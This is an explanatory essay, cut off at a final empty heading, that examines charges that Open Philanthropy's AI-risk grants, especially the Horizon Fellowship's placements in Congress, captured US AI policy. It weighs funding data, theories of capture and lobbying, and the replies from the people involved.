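# Did philanthropic money capture AI policy for catastrophic risk? The claims, the replies and the evidence

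## Open Philanthropy, its AI grants and the charge against it

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organization that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds malaria vaccine trials, farm animal welfare, housing reform and, since 2015, work on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Some of the AI money reaches people who advise governments. Since 2023, several critics have accused the organization of using that money to focus AI policy on the worry that advanced AI could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. The people and groups it funds reply that they supply expertise governments lack, and that they take no orders.

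### Whose money it is

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) dates its launch to 2011 and puts its giving so far at $7 billion, most of it from the couple. For most of those years, Open Philanthropy's staff found and recommended grants, and Good Ventures paid for them. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the organization's communications director says it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures." Almost all of the money therefore came from Moskovitz and Tuna during the period when most of the disputed grants were made.

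Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than its main funders, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It gives this shift toward other donors as the main reason for its new name. The communications director adds two smaller reasons: people kept confusing it with better-known organizations, and "open" no longer fit. In its early years, the staff published notes from nearly every conversation they held with experts, but they stopped as the organization grew. The new website also presents featured grants by fund instead of in one central database, which probably makes it harder for outsiders to add up who received what.

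### Effective altruism and the choice of AI

Open Philanthropy's founders and many of its early employees sympathized with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Early causes included malaria and farm animals. AI later became a major focus, especially for "longtermists," who hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. The movement's reputation suffered badly in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's public face, and a court later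 convicted him of fraud.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the effective altruism label carries "a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside the movement, but also that the organization pays for much of the movement's infrastructure. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, points out in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI has.

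The funder ranks causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much additional money could achieve). AI scored well on importance without anyone having to think disaster was likely. Berger says the funder originally reasoned that the probability was low but the stakes were enormous, which justified the attention. For illustration, a 1 percent chance of an event that kills eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A 0.1 percent chance amounts to eight million, about as many as lead poisoning causes in eight years, on the funder's own figure of a million a year.

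AI was a neglected cause in 2015, when few philanthropists were paying attention to it. Coefficient Giving (2025) also argues that competition leaves safety underfunded, because companies collect the rewards of more capable AI quickly, while the risks are distant, uncertain and fall on other people.

The weak point is the probability of catastrophe, because nobody can observe it. Open Philanthropy concedes that formal cost-effectiveness estimates are less informative for risks of this kind, and that it relies on qualitative comparison and ranking. Berger at first doubted that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed, but changed his mind as AI progress kept exceeding his expectations. In Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked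 what the claims rest on and how likely they are to come true, and called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction." AI has advanced a long way since then, which strengthens the case for having taken powerful AI seriously early but does not by itself establish how probable a catastrophe is.

### Catastrophic risk and present harms

In this dispute, catastrophic risk means the possibility that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, describes two routes to it: malicious people could misuse advanced systems, or humans could lose control of systems that act on their own. The funder thought such harm possible within, say, 15 years. The policy that critics most often cite is licensing, which would require companies to get government permission to build the most advanced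 AI systems. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, included a version in their 2023 framework for AI legislation.

Present harms are damage from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, privacy loss, fraud and job loss. One policy document that addresses them is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding principles that Venkatasubramanian helped write and the White House published in 2022. One principle is protection from discrimination by algorithms, which could mean testing a hiring program for bias before employers use it.

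Many rules would serve both aims. Incident reporting and outside audits, which the funder's call listed as worth developing, could catch a discriminatory system as well as a dangerous one. But the call excluded governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI," so a group that studies biased hiring software would have had little chance of a grant. The funder stated this preference publicly. It also invited proposals from across the political spectrum and expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff, though it warned that familiarity with its general outlook would probably help.

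### How much goes to AI, and how much to policy

According to the latest totals in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organization committed $168 million to AI work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. AI took about a third of its giving in 2025. The share for 2026 looks closer to half, since Smith reports that the organization expects to give away about $2 billion this year. That comparison is rough because some commitments run for years, such as the $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

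These totals cover more than AI policy. They are for what the funder calls "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding," where fieldbuilding means training people and building up organizations. Technical safety research alone accounted for $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. That leaves $194 million of the 2025 total for everything else, and policy can be only part of that. The organization's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new group that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The billion dollars is therefore the wrong figure for money spent on lobbying governments.

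The rest still has some bearing on policy. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists scholarships and advice for people seeking AI policy careers among Open Philanthropy's governance grants, along with training and advice for governments. Berger told Smith that regulators could later hire the kind of technical experts philanthropy supports now. The organization has also recently recruited Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Influence in Washington also costs less than laboratory research. Open Philanthropy spent just under $3 million on its first group of AI and biosecurity fellows, some of whom went to work in Congress. The size of the budget can therefore overstate or understate its effect on policy.

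### Two charges that often travel together

Critics tend to run two accusations together, and they need different evidence.

The ideological charge is that the donors' beliefs displaced other concerns. On this account, Moskovitz, Tuna and their staff sincerely think catastrophe deserves priority, but their sincerity doesn't excuse them. Because they have paid for many of the experts whom lawmakers hear, the argument goes, lawmakers have spent scarce time on catastrophe. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument in the Politico article. She worried that a focus on existential danger would turn lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and would produce policies that were "fundamentally inappropriate." Mike Levine, then a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that it funded many AI policy groups that did not particularly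 share its concern with catastrophe. To establish the charge, a critic has to show that lawmakers would otherwise have given their attention to something else, and that the money made the difference.

The commercial charge is that these donors favor rules that protect AI companies in which they have a stake. Licensing is again the standard example. To meet the terms of a license, a company has to pay for testing, security and lawyers. A rich company can afford that but a small rival may not be able to, so the rule reduces competition and makes the established companies more valuable. Raji argued that a licensing regime would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

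Levine argued that the economic effect would be the reverse, because rules aimed only at the most advanced models would impose costs on companies that already have vast resources and leave start-ups and independent researchers free. He is right about start-ups that stay below the threshold, but one that wanted to build its own frontier model would face the costs just as it tried to catch up. The AI companies also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners."

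Either the ideological or the commercial charge could be true without the other. A donor who owned no AI shares could still draw Congress's attention away from a rival concern, and an investor with no views about extinction could still pay for rules that protect an investment. A promise to give away all profits would answer part of the commercial charge but not the ideological one.

A newer version of the commercial worry concerns the whole field of AI safety more than any one donor's portfolio. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' stock market value, because much of the next wave of safety philanthropy would come from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Berger estimated that new giving to all causes could be around $40 billion a year if both companies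 went public and the new fortunes paid out a tenth of their assets annually. He also denied that Coefficient Giving is "the Anthropic Foundation." Anthropic has since gone public, as the Associated Press reported in November 2026 in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever." The conflict of interest Stan describes would exist even if every funder acted in good faith, because a safety group could publish a finding that makes its own donors poorer.

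### Accusers who disagree with one another

In 2023, critics including Raji and Venkatasubramanian objected that talk of future catastrophe was drawing lawmakers' attention away from people AI was already harming. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected in 2024 to outside donors paying for staff inside the government. Trump administration officials object that the safety rules effective altruists favor would slow American AI and let China pull ahead.

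Politico published its findings on privately paid AI fellows in October 2023, and Cruz opened his inquiry in July 2024. Trump administration officials took up the charge in 2025, and Open Philanthropy changed its name in November 2025. In mid-September 2026, after leading figures in AI called for slower development, President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax and the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). David Sacks, a Trump adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex." By November 2026 the White House had accused the effective altruism movement, in a memo, of preferring "shrimp over families," and Robinson was telling reporters that people misread the movement's ideas and that it could explain them better.

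In the autumn of 2026, criticism also came from outside government. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the student-run *Stanford Review*, Wang (2026) alleged a planned campaign by political committees, philanthropies and nonprofits to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, called effective altruism a justification Silicon Valley's elite had found for hoarding wealth.

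This wide range of accusers agrees that the money bought influence but disagrees about what the influence did, so their accusations don't corroborate one another about its effects. Raji feared rules that would entrench the largest AI companies and leave today's harms unaddressed. In September 2026 the administration complained that the rules would hold American AI back, and it did not ask for stronger protections against biased software. Each claim needs its own evidence about particular grants and laws, and proof of one would count against parts of another.

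## How to tell capture from advocacy and the supply of expertise

Most groups that try to influence policy have a funder, want something from government and hire people who agree with them, so a test for capture has to identify something more. Political scientists, economists and lawyers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly by studying companies and the agencies that regulate them. Much of their work applies to a donor like Open Philanthropy, but some of it needs adapting because the donor may be motivated mainly by a belief rather than profit.

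### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, has "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that is clear enough to be proved wrong, and show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

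Evidence of a motive is not enough to prove capture. If neighbors hear a father and son arguing days before the father's murder, the police have a reason to investigate the son but no grounds to convict him. Carpenter and Moss think scholars of regulation often forget this. Their example is an 1892 letter to a railroad president from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. Olney advised him not to seek repeal of the law behind the new railroad commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. The letter shows only what someone with a stake in the outcome predicted, though scholars have repeatedly quoted it as proof of capture. A donor's strategy memo would have the same limitation.

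Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak when special interests reduce a rule's benefits but the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong when the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced. An industry can also capture policy by weakening rules or blocking their enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. A company's defeat of a useful AI safety law could therefore count as capture, just as a donor's funding of a harmful one could.

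Carpenter and Moss accept that this demanding standard may miss real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished airline regulator that probably comes closest to meeting it, they find the proof that airlines caused the policy "elusive."

### When the interest is a belief

Carpenter and Moss define capture in terms of regulated industry, which doesn't quite describe a foundation, because a foundation doesn't have to obey the rules it campaigns for. But they use "regulated industry" as shorthand, and mention that activists might value safety or the environment more than the public does. On that reading, Open Philanthropy could capture AI policy without owning a share in any AI company, if its money led the government to give catastrophic risk more weight than the public interest justified.

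Intent is often hard to prove against a company, but a foundation that pays for policy work usually says that it wants to change policy. Every advocacy group says the same, so a foundation's stated intent does not help to tell capture from advocacy.

The public interest is much harder to identify when the money is philanthropic. An oil company that weakens a safety rule saves money whether or not the rule was a good one. A donor who pushes for AI safety rules thinks the public will gain from them, and may well be right if the danger is as great as the donor believes. So whether policy moved away from the public interest depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, which the two sides dispute. Critics who assume the risk is negligible and defenders who assume it is large have both assumed much of what they need to show about capture.

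In ProMarket, the online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Carpenter suggests getting around this by treating the laws Congress has passed as a measure of the public interest. That helps less with advanced AI, because in 2023 Congress had passed no law setting safety rules for it. It works better for older laws that already applied to AI. For example, if an agency stopped enforcing discrimination law against hiring software because donor-funded staff had steered it toward catastrophic risk, a critic could point to a clear departure from what Congress intended.

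### How the theories describe a paid fellow

Suppose a foundation worried about catastrophe funds a nonprofit that pays an AI specialist to work in a senator's office for a year, as the Horizon fellowship has done. Scholars of lobbying would disagree about what the foundation has bought.

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, would call the fellow's work a subsidy. They wanted to explain why lobbyists mostly lobby legislators who already agree with them, which is a strange way to buy or change votes. They argue that legislators care about more issues than they have time for, so lobbyists give their allies research, political intelligence and labor. On this account, the senator already wanted to work on AI and can now do more of it. Serlin and You (2026), in a paper on trade lobbying, also note that much of the evidence fits poorly with the idea that lobbying is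 an exchange of favors.

A subsidy can still take time from other issues. An office might split 100 staff hours a week evenly between AI and everything else, then receive 30 hours of outside help on AI. If the help comes without conditions, the office can cut its own AI work to 35 hours and end up with 65 hours on each. But if the outsiders give half an hour for every hour the office works on AI, the result can be different. In Hall and Deardorff's model, an office that switches fairly easily between issues would then put 60 of its own hours into AI, receive 30 more, and leave 40 for everything else.

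The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how readily the senator trades progress on one issue for progress on another. The example uses a value of 2, but at any value below 1, the matching help would free up time for other issues. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually resembles the matching version, because a legislator has to put in staff time and political capital to use the help. A fellow can draft a bill, but the senator has to introduce it and persuade colleagues to support it.

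Nobody may notice what the office drops, since it is probably far down the list. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig sees this as a kind of corruption. In Matt Yglesias's summary, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), legislators gradually spend more time on the parts of their agenda that moneyed groups share, although no one has taken a bribe.

Hall and Deardorff's basic model assumes that the senator's opinions are fixed. That is doubtful for AI in 2023, when many legislators had probably given the subject little thought. A fellow who arrives before the senator has a view may help form it.

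James Kwak, a law professor, would look at that process. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), he asks why American regulators so often sided with banks before the crash of 2007–2009. He argues that officials more readily accept ideas from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Some of his evidence comes from experiments. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than outsiders, even though the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another experiment, people labeled "stars," supposedly for doing well on a trivia quiz, received better offers in a bargaining game, although the experimenters had in effect assigned the label at random.

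On Kwak's account, the senator's other staff may trust the fellow's judgment over a civil rights group's memo because the fellow sits at the next desk, has an impressive technical background and goes to the same parties. These reasons have little to do with the quality of the judgment or the memo. Kwak expects this kind of influence to matter most when the subject is technical and the experts have high status. Both conditions hold for AI, including when the experts are people AI companies send to Washington.

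The theory's weakness is that it is very hard to test. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak wrote that the hard part was telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology," and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he conceded that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient explanation. Applying their usual standard to the fellow's case, Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the foundation set out to change the senator's thinking, that policy changed as a result, and that the public was worse off.

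### The democratic objection to foundations

One objection to the fellowship would apply even if it improved policy. The political theorist Rob Reich argues in his 2018 book *Just Giving* that a large foundation exercises private power over public matters and answers to almost nobody. Unlike a company or a politician, a foundation has no customers or voters to lose. The public also helps pay for the donor's choices through tax relief.

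Reich thinks foundations can justify themselves by paying for long-term experiments that companies and governments neglect, with democratic institutions then deciding which results to adopt. That defense suits early research on AI risk quite well, but it suits paying for congressional staff less well, because those staff help make the decisions. The objection applies equally to foundations that fund work on discrimination or privacy.

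Hall and Deardorff reach a similar worry from the opposite starting point, writing that "representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." Legislators who accept help from their allies face no ethical test, but groups that can afford to help get more of the legislators' effort.

### Six questions

These theories suggest asking about six features of any payment meant to influence policy: control, effect, crowding out, disclosure, openness to challenge and private gain. Control and effect come from Carpenter and Moss, who require both action and a change in policy, and crowding out comes from Hall and Deardorff. Disclosure and openness to challenge matter because officials can discount advice, or look for a second opinion, only if they know where it came from. Asking about private gain separates the commercial charge against Open Philanthropy from the ideological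 one.

| Question | Evidence for capture | Evidence against | Fits ordinary advocacy too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: did officials and the public know who paid? | The payer hid its role or used a go-between that did not name it | Officials knew who the payer was and what it wanted | A group argues for its known position and names its funders |
| Control: did the payer choose the people or the conclusions? | The payer edited findings or dropped grantees who disagreed | Grantees contradicted the payer and kept their funding | The payer backed people who already agreed with it |
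| Effect: did policy differ from what it would have been? | Officials adopted something they had not planned and only the payer's grantees wanted | Officials had the same plan before the money arrived, or rejected the advice | Officials changed their minds after hearing a good argument |
| Crowding out: did other concerns lose out? | Staff time or hearings moved from another concern to the payer's | Work on both concerns grew | Several groups competed for attention and some got less |
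| Private gain: did the payer profit? | The payer kept a stake that the policy made more valuable | The payer had no stake, or the policy cost it money | A company openly lobbies for its own profits |
| Openness: could opponents check and contest the advice? | Officials relied on private advice that opponents never saw | Officials published the advice and answered objections | Both sides briefed officials in private |

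The answers don't count equally. If the funding didn't affect policy, there may have been an attempt at capture, but there was no capture. Choosing people is normal for a funder and much less worrying than choosing conclusions. It becomes more serious when those people work inside government, where colleagues may take them for neutral staff.

Effect and crowding out are the hardest to establish, because both require a guess at what would have happened otherwise. If hearings on discrimination become rarer after a fellow arrives, the cause might be a new committee chair. Even a critic with strong evidence on all six questions would need to explain why the resulting policy was bad for the public. The same applies to critics of AI companies, whose methods of influence researchers have begun to catalog.

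### Measuring what a donor's money does

Economists have come close to answering some of these questions for corporate charity. When a US agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite public comments, and it publishes a discussion of them with the final rule. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched those comments to tax records of grants from corporate foundations. The data cover 892 large companies that commented on at least one rule between 2003 and 2016, and 11,002 nonprofits that commented and had received money from a corporate foundation. The companies filed about 16,000 comments and the nonprofits about 52,000.

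The researchers checked whether a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rule as a company after receiving money from that company. The chance that any one company and nonprofit would comment on the same rule in a given year was only 0.175 percent. It was 76 percent higher if the company had given the nonprofit a grant that year or the year before. The estimate compares each pair with itself at other times, so it doesn't just reflect shared interests, such as drug companies and health charities both caring about health rules. When the researchers also allowed for how active each organization was that year, the increase was 46 percent. In that stricter comparison, grants in the year after a comment made no difference.

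The researchers then used a program to measure how similar the comments' vocabulary was, with extra weight on rarer words. After a grant, a nonprofit's comment was closer than usual to its donor's by 6.1 percent of a standard deviation, which is a small difference, and the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak. Because people can use the same words to argue opposite things, the researchers also scored how negative each comment was. They found no sign that companies were funding opponents, but the tone of the comments didn't become more alike either.

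When a company and its recent grantee both commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment by 16 percent of a standard deviation. Agencies that regularly name commenters also cited the company 33 percent more often. Across all agencies, the citation estimates were much smaller, and some were not statistically significant. Controlling for the companies' lobbying spending barely changed the main results.

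This is good evidence that corporate grants and grantees' comments are correlated, and that agencies pay more attention to companies whose grantees also comment. It is weaker evidence that the rules changed, because the researchers studied the agencies' discussion of the rules, not the legal text. They also couldn't see gifts that companies made directly or executives made personally. In an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, they call corporate foundation grants "virtually undetectable" to citizens and civil servants who lack detailed records.

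A similar study of AI policy would need dated records of grants from Open Philanthropy, other foundations and AI companies, including money that passed through intermediaries. It would also need a record of what each grantee said before and after its first grant. Bertrand and colleagues could compare a nonprofit's comment with its donor's, but a foundation may not file comments, in which case researchers would have to find its views elsewhere, such as in its calls for proposals.

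The best comparison would be with groups that narrowly missed out on a grant, since they probably held similar views to the winners. Only the funder is likely to know which groups those were. Researchers would also need drafts of bills and orders from before and after the advice arrived, but much of what a fellow writes for a senator never becomes public.

Even then, the sample would be small. *Hall of Mirrors* draws on more than 5,000 rules and hundreds of donors, while AI policy has had one dominant philanthropic funder and a handful of major laws and orders. An effect of 6 percent of a standard deviation would almost certainly be too small to detect. For AI, we may learn more from detailed case studies than from statistics, especially where drafts or emails survive.

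### Choosing allies and changing minds

A donor's payment to an expert does not by itself show that the donor has captured the expert. Donors look for people who agree with them, so the expert may well have held the same views before receiving the money. If funding were enough to prove capture, most policy groups on every side of the AI debate would count as captured, since nearly all of them take money from someone who likes their views.

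Bertrand and colleagues face this problem too. Their results might mean that nonprofits change their comments in return for money, or that companies find nonprofits that already agree with them and help those nonprofits be heard. They think the timing makes the second explanation less plausible, but they don't rule it out. A group that changes its own position is better evidence of persuasion. One of their examples is an association of children's dentists that had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but began to describe the scientific evidence as "unclear" around the time it accepted $1 million from the Coca-Cola Foundation. Even there, the timing alone can't prove that the money caused the change.

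Defenders of funded experts sometimes make the opposite mistake of concluding that there can't be a problem because the experts are sincere. Sincerity is a good answer to an accusation of bribery, but not to Kwak, who expects officials under cultural capture to believe what they say, or to Hall and Deardorff, who describe legislators as sincere throughout.

A donor can change policy without changing any expert's mind. Suppose ten experts brief Congress on AI, five worried mainly about catastrophe and five mainly about present harms. A donor then pays for ten more, all of whom were already worried about catastrophe. All ten are honest and would say the same thing without the money. But Congress now hears from fifteen experts worried about catastrophe and five worried mainly about present harms, and a legislator who doesn't know about the donor may think that expert opinion has shifted.

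Bertrand and colleagues make the same point about regulators, who can misread a nonprofit's decision to comment if they don't know whose funding made it possible. Disclosure only partly helps. A legislator who knows about the donor can give less weight to the number of experts but still won't hear from the ones nobody paid for. Whether the extra ten make things worse also depends on who was already advising Congress. If AI companies had already sent fifty lobbyists to argue against any new rules, the donor may have made the advice Congress hears less lopsided.

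## Fellows and staff on outside salaries in Congress and federal agencies

Since 2022, Open Philanthropy has helped pay for AI and biosecurity specialists to work in Senate offices and federal agencies, where they can draft bills and brief lawmakers. Most of the dispute is about one program, now called the Horizon Fellowship. A second dispute is about staff whom universities and nonprofits lent to the Biden administration. Critics often treat the two arrangements as one, although the money can come from different sources.

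### From application to job

Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, thought of the fellowship while recruiting for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. Many candidates knew a lot about AI but had never worked in policy, which made them risky to hire, he recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He had no nonprofit of his own, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a program for such candidates. In 2022 he co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which then took over the program.

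In January 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first 15 fellows and the cost of running the program, or about $191,000 per fellow. Ten fellows went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. One of the Senate fellows joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, and the other joined a Commerce subcommittee.

Open Philanthropy chose fellows partly for how well their outlook matched its own. Its 2021 call for applicants, posted on a discussion forum for effective altruists, listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" first among three criteria, ahead of aptitude for policy work and some relevant expertise. Program staff, answering questions on the forum as "Technology Policy Fellowship", wrote that they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared the funder's focus on the long-term effects of a few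 technologies. Applicants also had to explain how their plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals. In the next call, Open Philanthropy (2022) dropped the word "longtermist" from the criterion but still wanted alignment with its priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks.

The people it picked were more varied than those criteria suggest. According to the biographies Open Philanthropy published, at least three of the 15 had worked at institutes concerned with existential or long-term risk. Another had worked on AI bias at the Census Bureau and organized for Data for Black Lives, a civil rights group. Heinrich's fellow came from the chipmaker Nvidia. One fellow who had researched algorithmic fairness joined a project on equity in government technology at the Center for Democracy and Technology, so the grant paid for some of the work that critics feared it would displace.

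Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's latest call, which does not require candidates to share a funder's priorities. Candidates answer written questions, give references, sit for interviews and complete a short paid work test. Those who succeed train part-time from January to March, mostly online, in how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. The training ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of technology experts. Those contacts help fellows find a job, but Kwak thinks social ties of this kind also make officials more receptive to one group's ideas than another's.

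Fellows then spend about two months finding a host. They choose where to apply, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most receive several offers, and nearly all find a place. Horizon selects the pool of fellows, but each office decides which of them to take, if any.

Once the placement starts, Horizon pays the salary and the host directs the work. For the 2027 group, the base salary is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, a new class whose members typically have 12 or more years of experience. Everyone gets another $17,000 toward benefits. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. Their placements last six months and the others last a year, with the possibility of a second term. For the 2022 round of applications, the rules in Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*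 required both the funder and the host to agree to a second term.

Horizon counts more than 100 fellows and alumni, and reports that over 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government. In one early case, the Senate Commerce Committee hired its AI fellow. The donor stops paying once the committee hires the fellow, but its choice of whom to train still affects who advises the committee.

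### Who pays for Horizon

Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon spent $4.2 million that year, according to Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The gift could have covered nearly three years of spending at that rate.

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, puts the grants Horizon received from 2022 to 2024 at $30.1 million. Good Ventures gave 39 percent of it. Another 58 percent, or $17.4 million, came through National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which manage donor-advised funds. A donor to one of these funds recommends where the money should go, but the manager makes the grant and is named in the filings. Moskovitz and Tuna could have given some of this money, or all of it could have come from people who disagree with them.

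Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its many donors "span the ideological spectrum" (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). It takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it also turns away donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. That rule would exclude a donor trying to buy a clause in a bill, but not one who wants more people in Washington to take a subject seriously, which is closer to what critics accuse Open Philanthropy of doing.

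### What Politico found in 2023

By October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Horizon fellows were working in some of the offices most important to AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to develop it, and each had a fellow. Senator Blumenthal, who had just proposed AI licensing, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. At least two attended a closed Senate forum on AI that September with senators and technology executives.

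The pattern could have arisen without any plan, though it looks deliberate. People who want to work on AI policy will apply to the offices writing it, and those offices have the most use for their help.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. But the reporter had found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. Open Philanthropy also wrote there that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation."

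The document alone is ambiguous, since a program can welcome like-minded people without preferring them. The forum posts are stronger evidence because they made alignment a selection criterion. That criterion favored people who shared the funder's priorities, though it was not quite a test of belief, since a person can think AI deserves attention without believing that it may kill everyone. The denials may be accurate for Horizon in 2023 but misleading about how the program began.

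Mike Levine, the Open Philanthropy spokesperson, also said that even before Horizon became independent, the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows." Zwetsloot says he ran the project himself. Both statements fit the forum posts if Zwetsloot's team made the choices using criteria published under Open Philanthropy's name.

### The ethics objections and the replies

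Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He also objected to fellows drafting legislation or educating lawmakers on subjects where their funder could gain. Open Philanthropy, however, told applicants on its program page that congressional fellows would help draft legislation and educate members about technology.

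Stretton also accused the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress." The accusation fits Blumenthal's fellow better than most of the others, but even he no longer worked for OpenAI. Asked about fellows from big AI companies, Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some former employees are quite critical of the companies because of what they saw there. The argument that a philanthropy's fellows serve the industry rests on Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy's other ties to AI companies, and is separate from the objection to outside salaries.

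David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the money's source. He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a seemingly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

The comparison is good, but the concealment was partial at most. Open Philanthropy named the first 15 fellows, their hosts and the size of the grant on its website. Outsiders couldn't find out how much it gave afterwards. Levine would not tell Politico how much the funder had spent on fellows since the first grant, saying the number was "in flux," and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy.

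Zwetsloot responded to the wider charge by saying that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals," that its fellows disagreed about existential danger and that Horizon did not direct them to particular offices. He and Levine both pointed out that other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for congressional technology fellows. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon alongside programs from the Geological Society of America and the Health and Aging Policy Fellows. Outside fellowships are plainly normal in the Senate. That supports the arrangement itself, but it doesn't show whether one funder's choice of subjects has distorted what the Senate works on.

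An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing and research. Young's spokesperson said his fellow specialized in biosecurity and had little to do with AI. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee said its fellow advanced the committee's own priorities, including innovation and American competitiveness. Rounds's office did not reply.

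Blumenthal's answer matters most, because licensing is the policy critics trace to this network. His spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on licensing, only that the senator made "his own, independent decisions." He probably did, but a senator can decide independently and still rely on a briefing that only one person in the office knew enough to write.

### Staff on loan, and who pays them

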